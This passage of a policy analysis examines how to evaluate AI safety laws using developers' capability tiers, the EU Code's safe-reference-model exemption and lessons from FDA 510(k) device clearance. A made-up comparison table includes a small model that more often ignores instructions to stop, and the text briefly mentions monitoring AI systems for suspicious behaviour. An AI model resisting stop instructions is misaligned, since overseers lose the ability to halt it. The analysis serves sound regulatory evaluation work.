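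The safeguards differ too. For the lower tier in the table, Anthropic promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security controls on the model's weights. For the higher tier, Anthropic plans to extend these protections to more kinds of use. It thinks the whole industry would probably need much stronger security at that point, but it will not commit to providing that security alone.

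OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development, even if it never plans to release the Critical model. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model at a critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company also recommends a level of security for the weights, but can accept a lower level if it matches what other developers apply to similarly capable models. Competitors' weak safeguards can therefore lower the safeguards that go with a tier. An evaluator would do better to apply a fixed checklist of safeguards to every developer.

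Companies that sign the EU Code must define measurable tiers, based on the model's capabilities, for each systemic risk they identify. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. Each company writes its own definitions, so the Code does not make the tiers comparable across companies.

### Who decides that a model has reached a tier

In nearly every case, the developer decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat analysis behind each threshold, but the company's leaders can override the group. The GovAI commentary criticizes Google DeepMind for not explaining what happens when internal teams disagree.

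For some ratings, outsiders lack the evidence to make their own assessment. For example, Google DeepMind may judge its AI-research levels partly by how much AI is speeding up its own research. This is sensible, since the company probably knows more about that than any test could reveal.

A few developers give no rating. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists framework classifications in biology and chemistry for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no dangerous-capability testing in those areas for DeepSeek's R1. A developer that doesn't test for an ability isn't placed in a tier, so the comparison could leave out the least careful companies.

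### Entries as observations

The simplest design treats each developer's first entry into a tier as one observation. Later models in the same tier don't count, because they mostly inherit the first one's safeguards. For each entry, the evaluator records whether every safeguard on the checklist was working at release, how late any missing ones were added, and whether anyone outside the company tested them. The evaluator then compares entries from before and after the law.

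How late a safeguard is depends on the date from which the delay is counted. Suppose employees get a model on March 1, customers get it on April 1, and the last safeguard starts working on April 15. That safeguard is 45 days late for employees and 14 days late for customers. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, so under its rules only the 14 days matter. For a Critical model at OpenAI, the delay would be counted from an even earlier date, during development. It is best to record both delays for every developer.

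Anthropic's policy makes entries for models it uses only internally easier to date. If the company determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. But employees may have been using the model for some time by then.

This design's main advantage is that it compares models of roughly similar danger. Anthropic's small model refused more malware requests in 2026 than its predecessor had in 2025, but the two were hard to compare because the newer model was also more capable. Tiers reduce this problem. Opus 4 from May 2025 and Haiku 5.5 from October 2026 differ in size, price and age, but Anthropic has applied its protections against biological weapons to both, so an evaluator can assess how well those protections worked on each model.

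Models with similar capabilities can pose different risks. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) points out that a highly capable model need not be high-risk and that a less capable one may still have dangerous tendencies. He proposes combining capability triggers with benchmarks that test directly for harmful behaviour. An evaluator could adapt this by choosing models from the same capability tier and comparing their results on a safety benchmark. Those results would show how well the safeguards worked, while a record of the safeguards would show only that they existed.

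### The entries so far

The table lists five entries from 2025 and 2026.

| Entry | Date | Basis for the rating | Safeguards | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological weapons (Opus 4) | May 2025 | Precaution | In place at launch, but one classifier later had an eleven-month gap | Deloitte tested the model's abilities |
| OpenAI, High in biology (ChatGPT agent) | July 2025 | Precaution | In place at launch, according to OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards |
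| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity (GPT-5.3-Codex) | February 2026 | Precaution | Disputed | A watchdog complained after release |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity (GPT-6 Astra) | By December 2026 | OpenAI's assessment | Not clear from the outside test | UK AI Security Institute tested the model with safeguards off |
| Anthropic, automated AI research (no single model) | November 2026 | Expectation | Still considering the implications | METR examined the company's progress |

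The table has no row for Google DeepMind. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the company's critical capability levels in 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policy documents. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both critical levels for AI research as not reached.

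Alert thresholds could supply more observations because developers reach them earlier. But Google DeepMind can respond to an alert by moving the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. An evaluator who counted alerts would need to record each move.

The first row shows why recording safeguards only at release is not enough. Anthropic had its protections in place when it launched Opus 4, so an evaluator who checked only then would have recorded full compliance. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that the company later disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it had not noticed at the time. This gap apparently led to the 133 million unfiltered contractor chats.

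### How much ten entries could show

Five developers and two tiers give at most ten entries in any one area of risk. Suppose five come before a law and five after, and all five later entries have working safeguards at release. Ten entries can be divided into two equal groups in 252 ways. If only one of the earlier five had working safeguards, 6 of the 252 divisions would produce a gap as large, for a one-sided p-value of 2.4%. If two of them did, 21 divisions would, and the p-value would be 8.3%, above the conventional 5% level. A more ordinary improvement, from two in five to four in five, would arise by chance about 26% of the time.

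The actual sample is smaller, with only five entries in the table, two from before SB 53 took effect and three from after. There are only ten ways to choose two entries from five, so no result could have a one-sided p-value below 10%. The entries also cover three different risks, which undermines the assumption that they are comparable.

More developers would help with this problem, but each would still enter a tier only once, so none could appear in the same tier both before and after the law. The evaluator must either compare different developers or compare one developer's entries into different tiers. In the first case, the early entrants are likely to be the technical leaders and the late ones their followers. Followers can copy safeguards that the leaders have already developed and published, which would make a law look more effective than it was. They may also be less careful, which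 would make it look less effective. In the second case, the higher tier is more dangerous and its safeguards are harder to build, so a developer could become more careful and still introduce them later.

The developer's control over the rating is at least as serious a problem. A company loses little by announcing that a model has reached a tier if its safeguards are ready, but if they aren't, it has a reason to run another test or conclude that the evidence is still ambiguous. Companies will therefore tend to announce ratings when their safeguards are ready, and in almost every entry the safeguards will appear to have been on time.

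SB 53 may strengthen this incentive to give models lower ratings, because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The watchdog could accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards only because OpenAI had chosen to treat the model as High. If the law makes companies more reluctant to give high ratings, the models that still receive them may be the best-prepared ones, and the data would then suggest that practices had improved when they had not.

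Precautionary ratings cause the opposite problem. When Anthropic launched Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not established that the model needed them, and OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. Such caution is welcome, but it puts weaker models in the same tier as models that clearly belong there. If a company becomes more cautious, its models will also enter tiers earlier, which could look like faster growth in dangerous abilities. The evaluator should record the reason for each rating and check whether the result changes when precautionary ratings are excluded.

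A better solution is for an outside group to assign the tiers. It could run the same tests on every developer's models, including older ones whose weights the developer has kept, and define each tier by a fixed score. This would separate the ratings from the developer's interests. The approach would work better for rating hacking ability than AI research ability, where the best tests can no longer distinguish between the strongest models and much of the evidence comes from inside the company.

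### Definitions that move

A tier outlasts a model only if its definition does too. Anthropic's lower biological tier used to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current version covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model whose main danger was helping to build a radiological weapon could have qualified for the old tier but not the current one.

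Another tier was removed before any model had entered it, so an evaluation triggered by Anthropic's first entry into that tier would never happen. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned fully automating entry-level AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its policy, and the current text has no tier for entry-level research. The nearest tier requires models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or a dramatic acceleration of progress.

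Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research reportedly once included a figure, "2x", which the company later dropped. The GovAI commentary describes the current levels as covering models that can "substantially accelerate or automate AI development". Two people who agree that AI has made progress 1.8 times faster would also agree that this falls short of 2x, but they could disagree about whether it is substantial. The company could also judge the same figure differently from one year to the next. If Google DeepMind enters this tier in 2027, outsiders may not be able to tell whether its models met an unchanged standard or the company changed its reading of "substantially".

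Mowshowitz expects developers to make such changes when they are most convenient. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the developer to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold when it technically hasn't. The company may be acting sensibly in both cases, but the evaluator can no longer rely on the rating to match the written tier. The evaluator also can't assume that revisions are neutral on average, since Zhu found that three quarters of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

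### Anthropic's threshold decision of November 2026

Anthropic's rating for AI research shows how hard it can be to establish even who entered a tier and when. Under the current policy, one way to meet the threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

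Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together multiply "effective" scale by 9. Two such years multiply it by 81, so one year at double the rate would too. This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic clarified this only in April 2026, after readers pointed out that the previous wording could mean either.

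Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the decision through the documents Anthropic filed for its planned share sale. On October 26 the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 9 it wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

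The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's direction. Together they mean that Anthropic entered a capability tier without any particular model having reached it, so the developer has in effect become the unit of evaluation for this tier.

The date of entry is also open to dispute. METR thought it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against that view. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation and had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic's own date is November 10. The European Commission gained its power to fine developers on August 2, so an evaluator of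 EU enforcement would place the entry before that change if using the July date and after it if using either November date.

A company that waits for a benchmark to show faster progress will apply its safeguards late, because the research behind that progress will already have taken place. This is a good reason to let expectations count, but outsiders cannot then check the rating. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted its forecasts, among other material, from METR's assessment.

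It is unclear what safeguards now follow. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Its plans for this tier include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and internal testing that is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programs combined.

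Whether outside review is required may depend on the same distinction between a model and the company. The policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has, the requirement might not yet apply, so an evaluator could be wrong to assume that entering the tier automatically triggers outside review. Anthropic could still choose a review, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request one.

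The decision was also easy to miss. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who collected ratings only from system cards would have recorded that Anthropic had not entered the tier.

### When every leading model is in the top tier

A study that compares developers' entries into capability tiers cannot evaluate a law that takes effect after all five developers have entered both tiers, because there will be no new entries to compare with the old ones. The evaluator could instead study whether safeguards keep working, which they failed to do during Anthropic's eleven-month gap, but that would be a different study and would need continuous access to company records.

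The top tier also hides growing differences, because it has no upper limit. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, a rating that the UK AI Security Institute's tests support. Critical is OpenAI's highest tier, so a model released next year that was far better at hacking would get the same rating. Similarly, using the figures in Anthropic's example, progress at double the normal rate multiplies effective scale by 81 in a year, and at four times the normal rate by 6,561. Both would meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

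If models in the top tier become more dangerous, the tier no longer holds danger constant, which was the reason for using it. If safeguards then stay the same, the evaluator will record no change although the risk has grown. If safeguards improve just enough to keep up, the evaluator will record an improvement although the risk is the same.

The EU Code partly solves this by requiring developers to define at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it should have to define a tier above Critical for these two models. Each new tier lets evaluators observe what happens when a model enters it, though a developer can satisfy the requirement with a tier so high that no model will reach it for years. Evaluators can also divide the top tier themselves, for instance by the number of standard hacking tasks a model completes, as long as they choose the dividing lines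 before they look at the safeguards.

### The case for revising the tiers

Fixed tier definitions would make evaluation easier, but developers wrote the early ones before they knew much about the risks. Anthropic's first thresholds proved ambiguous when its models approached them. The company still thinks it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it prefers to argue each case. If a tier had been frozen in 2023, evaluators would have consistently measured something that experts no longer considered the main danger.

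Some revisions also make frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind added its tracked levels in April 2026 so that its process would start before a model could cause severe harm. The GovAI commentary calls this good practice but criticizes the company for not explaining how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm. Anthropic revised its novel-weapons tier in May, aiming to describe the threat more accurately. An evaluator who treated every new definition as an evasion would penalize companies for updating their frameworks as they learn more.

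Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that the company could always revise its policy and had explicitly warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise. This is a reasonable defence of the company's right to revise, but it doesn't help an evaluator who needs the old and new tiers to mean the same thing.

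Developers could keep that link by rating their current models under both the old and new definitions whenever they change one. This would take little extra work because there are only a handful of leading models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already has sections on its updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, where the old ratings could appear beside the new. If a model is in the tier under the old definition but not the new one, readers would know that the definition had changed, not the model. The developer would have to do this when it revises the definition, while its staff still have the tests and judgment behind the old rating.

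## Accepting a new product because it resembles an old one

Capability tiers group models of similar danger so that an evaluator can compare them. Regulators also rely on resemblance to save work, giving a lighter check to a new product that is close enough to one that has already passed a safety review. The EU's Code of Practice has such a rule for AI models, and US law has had one for medical devices since 1976. Both rules let regulators apply a conclusion about an older product to a newer one. An evaluator of AI laws would like to do roughly the same once companies have retired the models in a study.

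### Safe reference models in the EU Code

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the EU rule in Appendix 2 of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A developer may compare a new model with a *safe reference model* and skip some of the Code's duties if the new model is "similarly safe or safer". The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, and must always assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

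An older model needs a track record to serve as the reference. It can qualify by having been on the market before the Code was published, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates to July 10, 2025. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, meets this condition. A later model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, the developer must have judged its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the decision to accept the risks is mainly the developer's.

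The developer must also know the reference model well, including its architecture, abilities, behavioural tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that developers know their own models this well, but it assumes the same for another company's model only if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights. OpenAI could therefore hardly use a Claude model as its reference. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A newly discovered way around its safeguards could be one.

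The developer then works through the ways the new model could cause harm. To accept the model as similar, it must foresee no scenario that differs materially from those for the reference. The developer also runs light benchmarks, which are quick but should still be state of the art. The new model may not score higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, except within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.

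Benchmark scores alone are not enough, because a new model could score the same as the reference model but have weaker filters, or score lower but be more likely to deceive its users. The new model can therefore be accepted only if the developer also knows of no difference between the two that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

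### The safety margin

Test scores are uncertain, and a developer may know less about the reference model than about the new one. Samwald and colleagues therefore require a "sufficiently wide safety margin", but they give no figure for it.

Suppose the new model and the reference each succeed at about 60% of a benchmark's 200 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 4.9 points. To be 95% confident that the new model is no better than the reference, the developer would need it to score about 8 points lower (1.645 × 4.9). With 2,000 tasks, about 2.5 points would be enough. Giving both models the same tasks would usually reduce the required gap further.

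A developer could also use the uncertainty in its own favour by running a small benchmark, finding that the new model scores 6 points higher, and calling the difference measurement error. The safety margin should prevent this, but unless it is set as a number, the AI Office would have to argue each case.

### What the developer is spared

If a new model qualifies for a risk, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release. After release, the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to study that risk, which would normally include access to the version with the fewest safeguards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the model's report. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the developer has identified, it can skip the six-monthly updates for its most capable models.

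The developer still has to run its own evaluations and send the AI Office a report in which it justifies its choice of reference and the comparison. The AI Office can therefore see how developers use the rule, but outsiders mostly can't, because developers don't have to publish summaries of the reports for models that benefit from it.

An evaluator should record which models were exempt. Suppose a developer commissions outside tests for all four of its models one year and for four of its eight models the next. It may have become less careful, or it may have released four small models that qualified for the exemption.

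If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or do everything it skipped. Six months is a long time for a product that may be on sale for little more than a year, as most Claude models are. Several new models may also depend on the same reference, so a single discovery about it could undermine all of them.

A retired reference model may keep its status because nobody is examining it any more. The Code doesn't require the reference to still be on the market, and it defines post-market monitoring as ending when the model leaves the market. After that, new evidence against the model is less likely to appear, even if newer models that rely on it share its weaknesses.

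### A smaller and a larger sibling

Suppose a developer releases a large model in March after a full assessment, and a small one in June. The developer trained them separately. If it hadn't, the Commission would count them as one model. The table shows made-up results for the four risks that must be assessed, and higher scores mean more dangerous ability.

| Risk | Large model | Small model | Other relevant difference | Does the small model qualify? |
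|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | 64% | 47% | None known | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | 58% | 45% | Costs a twentieth as much to run | Perhaps not |
| Loss of control | 51% | 38% | More often ignores instructions to stop | No |
| Harmful manipulation | 60% | 61% | None known | Only if the 1-point gap is negligible or immaterial |

The small model scores lower on hacking, but an attacker could afford to run many copies of it at once. If that allows a kind of attack that the large model was too expensive for, the scenario is materially different. The small model's tendency to ignore instructions disqualifies it on loss of control, regardless of its score. The developer can therefore skip outside testing for weapons, but should commission it for loss of control and probably for cyberattacks. It's less clear whether the developer may skip the public summary, because the Code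 requires a model to qualify for every identified risk to escape the six-monthly updates but doesn't repeat this condition for the summary.

In September the developer releases a successor that scores 75% on the weapons benchmark, 11 points more than the large model. The successor fails the comparison and needs a full assessment, even if its safeguards are much better. The rule allows a developer to use an existing assessment for a model of about equal ability or a smaller model, but not for a more capable one.

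This limit makes sense for safety, because a test showing that a model can't help a novice build a weapon is weak evidence that a more capable model can't. But the rule would cover a cheaper model released alongside the flagship and not next year's flagship. That excludes the case that matters most for evaluating a law, since the models that replace retired ones are usually more capable.

A more capable model could still pass as similar to the reference model if the benchmark has become too easy. If both models score 98%, the new one may still be far better at harder tasks. To prevent this, the developer would have to disqualify the new model based on other known differences in ability, or use a harder benchmark.

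Small differences between models could also add up. Appendix 2 doesn't prevent a model that qualified by resemblance from becoming a reference itself, once the developer has completed its assessment and the AI Office has the report. If each new model scores 1 point higher than the last and the developer treats the difference as negligible, the tenth new model will score 10 points higher than the original. A developer that compared those two models would notice this, but the Code doesn't require that comparison.

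### Substantial equivalence for medical devices

Such chains have had decades to form among medical devices in the United States. About 98% of new devices that need review reach the market by *510(k) clearance*, according to Shapiro (2014) in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*. The manufacturer compares its device with a *predicate*, a device already legally marketed, and the FDA clears the new device if it finds the two *substantially equivalent*. The remaining devices go through premarket approval (a more demanding review of the device's own safety and effectiveness) or a variant of it.

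Under the U.S. Code, the two devices must have the same intended use. If the technology is also the same, they are substantially equivalent. If it differs, for instance in its materials or energy source, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The evidence can come from laboratory tests without patients. The FDA usually decides within 90 days, according to its *Premarket Notification 510(k)*.

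Devices sold before May 28, 1976, can serve as predicates because they were already on the market when the law took effect, much as AI models from before July 10, 2025, can serve as references under the Code. In *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* (2019), James O'Reilly, who helped draft the 1976 law, recalls that substantial equivalence was meant to be a temporary bridge between old devices and new ones.

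The agency's early memo *Premarket Notification Review Program* warned that judging equivalence too narrowly would put manufacturers through unnecessary premarket approval, while judging it too broadly would let devices with new risks onto the market without adequate control.

Each cleared device can become the predicate for another, so one old product can have many descendants. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* counts 183 descendants of a single mesh from before 1976. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each. The FDA's public files contained no clinical data on any of the eleven, although the summaries for six of them were missing.

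Differences too small to notice between one product and the next can add up over many generations. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* examines this problem in a surgical robot. Suppose 3% of patients with an implant need a second operation within five years, and each new generation of the implant raises that rate by a tenth. After ten generations the rate is 3% × 1.1^10, or about 7.8%. Probably nobody would notice a single increase, because a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 3.3% would need about 53,000 patients in each group.

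### Metal-on-metal hips

In a metal-on-metal artificial hip, the ball and the socket it turns in both have metal surfaces. The best-known failure among these hips is the ASR XL, made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced how it reached patients.

The 1976 law put medical devices into three classes by risk. Congress wanted the riskiest, Class III, to go through premarket approval, but allowed existing types to use 510(k) clearance until the FDA had decided how to regulate each one. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for the remaining decisions. Nineteen types of Class III device, including metal-on-metal hip implants, could still use 510(k) clearance in December 2012.

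The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its chain of predicates went back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 different socket components. A manufacturer may cite several predicates and combine their features, so a new device can resemble each predicate in some respect without closely resembling any of them as a whole.

*Framing the failure of medical implants* reports that the two metal surfaces wore against each other in patients and released tiny particles into the blood. Some patients had unexplained pain, and blood tests showed that a hip could be failing even without pain. DePuy had sold a related implant, the ASR resurfacing system, since 2003. In 2007, a year before the FDA cleared the ASR XL, Australia's joint registry reported that patients with the resurfacing system needed repeat surgery unusually often.

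The Australian registry reported a high rate of repeat surgery for the ASR XL itself in September 2008, two months after the clearance. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales found that about 13% of patients with the device had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled it worldwide that year. More than half a million Americans had received metal-on-metal hips of various makes, according to a study in *The Lancet* that RAPS covered.

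The registries recorded the same outcome for every make of artificial hip, much as the Toxics Release Inventory did for factories. This made it possible to detect what the comparison with predicates had missed, without knowing which earlier device the ASR XL resembled.

In January 2013, the FDA proposed requiring premarket approval for all metal-on-metal total hips. It issued the final order in February 2016, 26 years after Congress had asked for a schedule, and the requirement took effect that May. According to the FDA's *General Information about Hip Implants*, no approved metal-on-metal total hip has been on the US market since then.

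### Devices cleared on the basis of recalled ones

US law rules out a predicate only if the FDA took it off the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. A device can still be a predicate after its manufacturer voluntarily recalls it, as Rita Redberg, one of the three researchers who traced the ASR XL, told UCSF (2013). As written, the EU Code is stricter, because it disqualifies a reference model if there is any reasonable ground to think its risks are unacceptable.

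To study how much this matters, Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, began with all 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. A Class I recall is the FDA's most serious and indicates a high probability of serious harm or death. It is unrelated to the Class I category for low-risk devices.

The researchers identified predicates for 127 of the 156 devices, and 56 of those devices (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. They also found that 104 of the 156 had served as predicates for a total of 265 newer devices. Of those 104, 50 (48%) had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

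These percentages don't give the risk of using a recalled predicate, because every device in the starting sample had been recalled. To estimate that risk, the researchers compared descendants of recalled predicates with descendants of matched predicates that had no Class I recall. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

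The absolute risk is smaller than that ratio suggests. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, puts the chance of a Class I recall within nine years at 0.9% for devices with 510(k) clearance. If the matched devices had this average risk, those with recalled predicates would have a risk of about 5.8% over nine years.

The higher risk may come from a design flaw that the new device inherits from its predicate. It may also arise because both devices come from the same badly run factory or belong to a type of product that fails often, to the extent that the matching didn't account for these factors. If the factory is the cause, the recall is mainly a warning about the company, and the regulator should look at all of its products, including those whose predicates were never recalled.

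*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, a second study from 2023, by Everhart and colleagues, had a much larger sample and a broader outcome. It used software to extract predicates from public documents for devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. According to the University of Minnesota, the sample included more than 35,000 devices, and those citing three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were about 81% more likely to be recalled than those citing none. Devices that cited newer predicates, or several predicates, also had more recalls. Manufacturers did not have to tell the FDA that a predicate was under recall.

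Studies of distant ancestors need more caution. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* reports that 32 of 51 hip devices approved in 2019 and 2020 (63%) had at least one ancestor recalled for a design problem. Only 34 of the 2,118 hip devices since 1976 (1.6%) had such a recall. But if a new hip had 60 ancestors chosen at random, the chance that at least one had such a recall would be 1 − 0.984^60, or about 62%. The number of ancestors could therefore account for the whole 63%, even if no flaw had ever passed from one hip to the next.

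### The defence of the pathway, and later reforms

Shapiro defends substantial equivalence as the right approach for most devices, and the recall figures give that view some support. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that devices with full premarket approval were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled as those with 510(k) clearance, and 7.3 times as likely to have a Class I recall. Premarket approval handles the riskiest kinds of device, so one would expect more recalls, and the difference doesn't mean that the stricter review makes devices more dangerous. The figures do show that serious recalls are rare among devices that go through the lighter review.

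*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of earlier research, cites a study in which 80 of 113 very serious recalls (71%) involved devices with 510(k) clearance. About 98% of reviewed devices take that route, so the common criticism based on its share of recalls looks weaker. A better criticism is that 13 of the 80 recalls involved high-risk Class III devices, which Congress had intended for premarket approval. The ASR XL was also a Class III device cleared through 510(k), and its failure is stronger evidence against using the lighter review for high-risk implants than against using it for every device.

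Later reforms have tried to improve the choice of predicate or remove the need for one. In 2018 the FDA considered publishing a list of devices cleared using predicates more than ten years old, to encourage manufacturers to use newer ones. It dropped the emphasis on age after public comments. In *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), the FDA explains that an old implant may have long-term safety data that a new one lacks, while newer software may have better protection against hackers.

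The same draft guidance instead recommends predicates that the agency cleared using well-established methods, that perform at least as well as expected, and that have neither unresolved safety issues nor a design-related recall. These recommendations are not binding, and the FDA still listed the guidance as under construction in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Joseph Ross, one of Kadakia's co-authors, told Medical Xpress (2023) that closing the loophole that allows recalled predicates would take an act of Congress.

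The agency also lets some manufacturers show that a device meets agreed technical standards instead of comparing it directly with a predicate, according to Citeline's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway*. A fixed standard prevents the slow drift that chains of predicates allow, provided that somebody keeps it up to date.

Congress limited one kind of chain in December 2022. The FDA can now clear a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a device, which lets the manufacturer make them without a new submission. But under the U.S. Code, only the version from before the changes can serve as a predicate. The EU could adopt a similar rule for AI by requiring outside evaluators to have tested every reference model, which would stop developers from building long chains of exempted models.

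### Safety findings and regime effects

Even a perfect resemblance rule would carry only a finding that a product is safe enough. An evaluator of a law needs the regime effect, which is a different quantity:

safety finding: risk under the law ≤ acceptable level

regime effect = risk without the law − risk under the law

No comparison between two models under the same law can reveal what the risk would have been without it.

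Suppose that risk runs from 0 to 10 and that 5 is acceptable. A large model would have had a risk of 10 without the law and has a risk of 4 with it, so the regime effect, the reduction in risk due to the law, is 6. A smaller model in the same family has a risk of 3 under the law, so it qualifies as similarly safe or safer, whatever its risk would have been without the law. If the small model is too weak to do much damage, its risk would also have been 3 without the law, and the regime effect is zero. If its developer would otherwise have released it without safeguards, its risk might have been 9, and the regime effect is again 6.

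The exemption may itself make the Code's effect differ between the two models. The Code required outside testing of the large model but exempted the small one because it resembled the large one. If outside testing is part of how the Code reduces risk, the Code's effect on the small model is probably smaller. An evaluator who assumed the same effect for both models would credit the Code with the benefits of testing that the small model never had.

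A law can also have a large effect on a model that remains too risky, and no effect on one whose risk is acceptable. It might reduce one model's risk from 10 to 6, which is still above the acceptable level. Another model might have an acceptable risk of 2 because its developer was always careful, and would have had the same risk without the law.

Since May 2016, no metal-on-metal total hip has been on the US market, but the FDA's order on these hips didn't cause the whole decline. DePuy had recalled the ASR XL six years earlier, after the registries reported its failures, so the order can hardly have prevented any ASR XL operations. The order's effect depends on how many hips of other makes surgeons would have kept implanting without it, which the ASR XL's safety record cannot show.

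## When an effect measured on retired models holds for their successors

An evaluator who has estimated a law's effect on the AI models of 2025 and 2026 still has to justify applying that estimate to their more capable successors, a step called transport. The EU's rule on similar models doesn't provide that justification. Statisticians have worked out the conditions under which transport is justified, but frontier AI will often fail to meet them.

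### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures how a treatment affects people in each age group. The researchers then want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If 60-year-olds respond the same way in both cities, and likewise for every other age, nobody has to run a second trial. The researchers can keep the results for each age group from Los Angeles and weight them by the ages of New Yorkers:

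P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The term do(x) means that the researchers set the treatment themselves instead of observing who chose it. Subtracting the result without the treatment from the result with it gives the effect. In words:

effect in the new population = sum over all groups of (effect in the group × the group's new share)

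Statisticians call the groups *strata*. For an AI law, the strata could be kinds of task. The effect for each kind of task would come from a study of retired models, and its new share would come from developers' records of what customers ask current models to do.

The formula works only if the effect within each stratum is the same in both populations, so the strata must account for everything that both changes the effect and differs between the populations. If New Yorkers also smoke more, and smoking weakens the treatment, sorting people by age alone will give the wrong answer. The researchers must also have measured the effect in every stratum that occurs in the new population. If nobody over 80 took part in the Los Angeles trial, the formula has no effect estimate to use for New Yorkers over 80.

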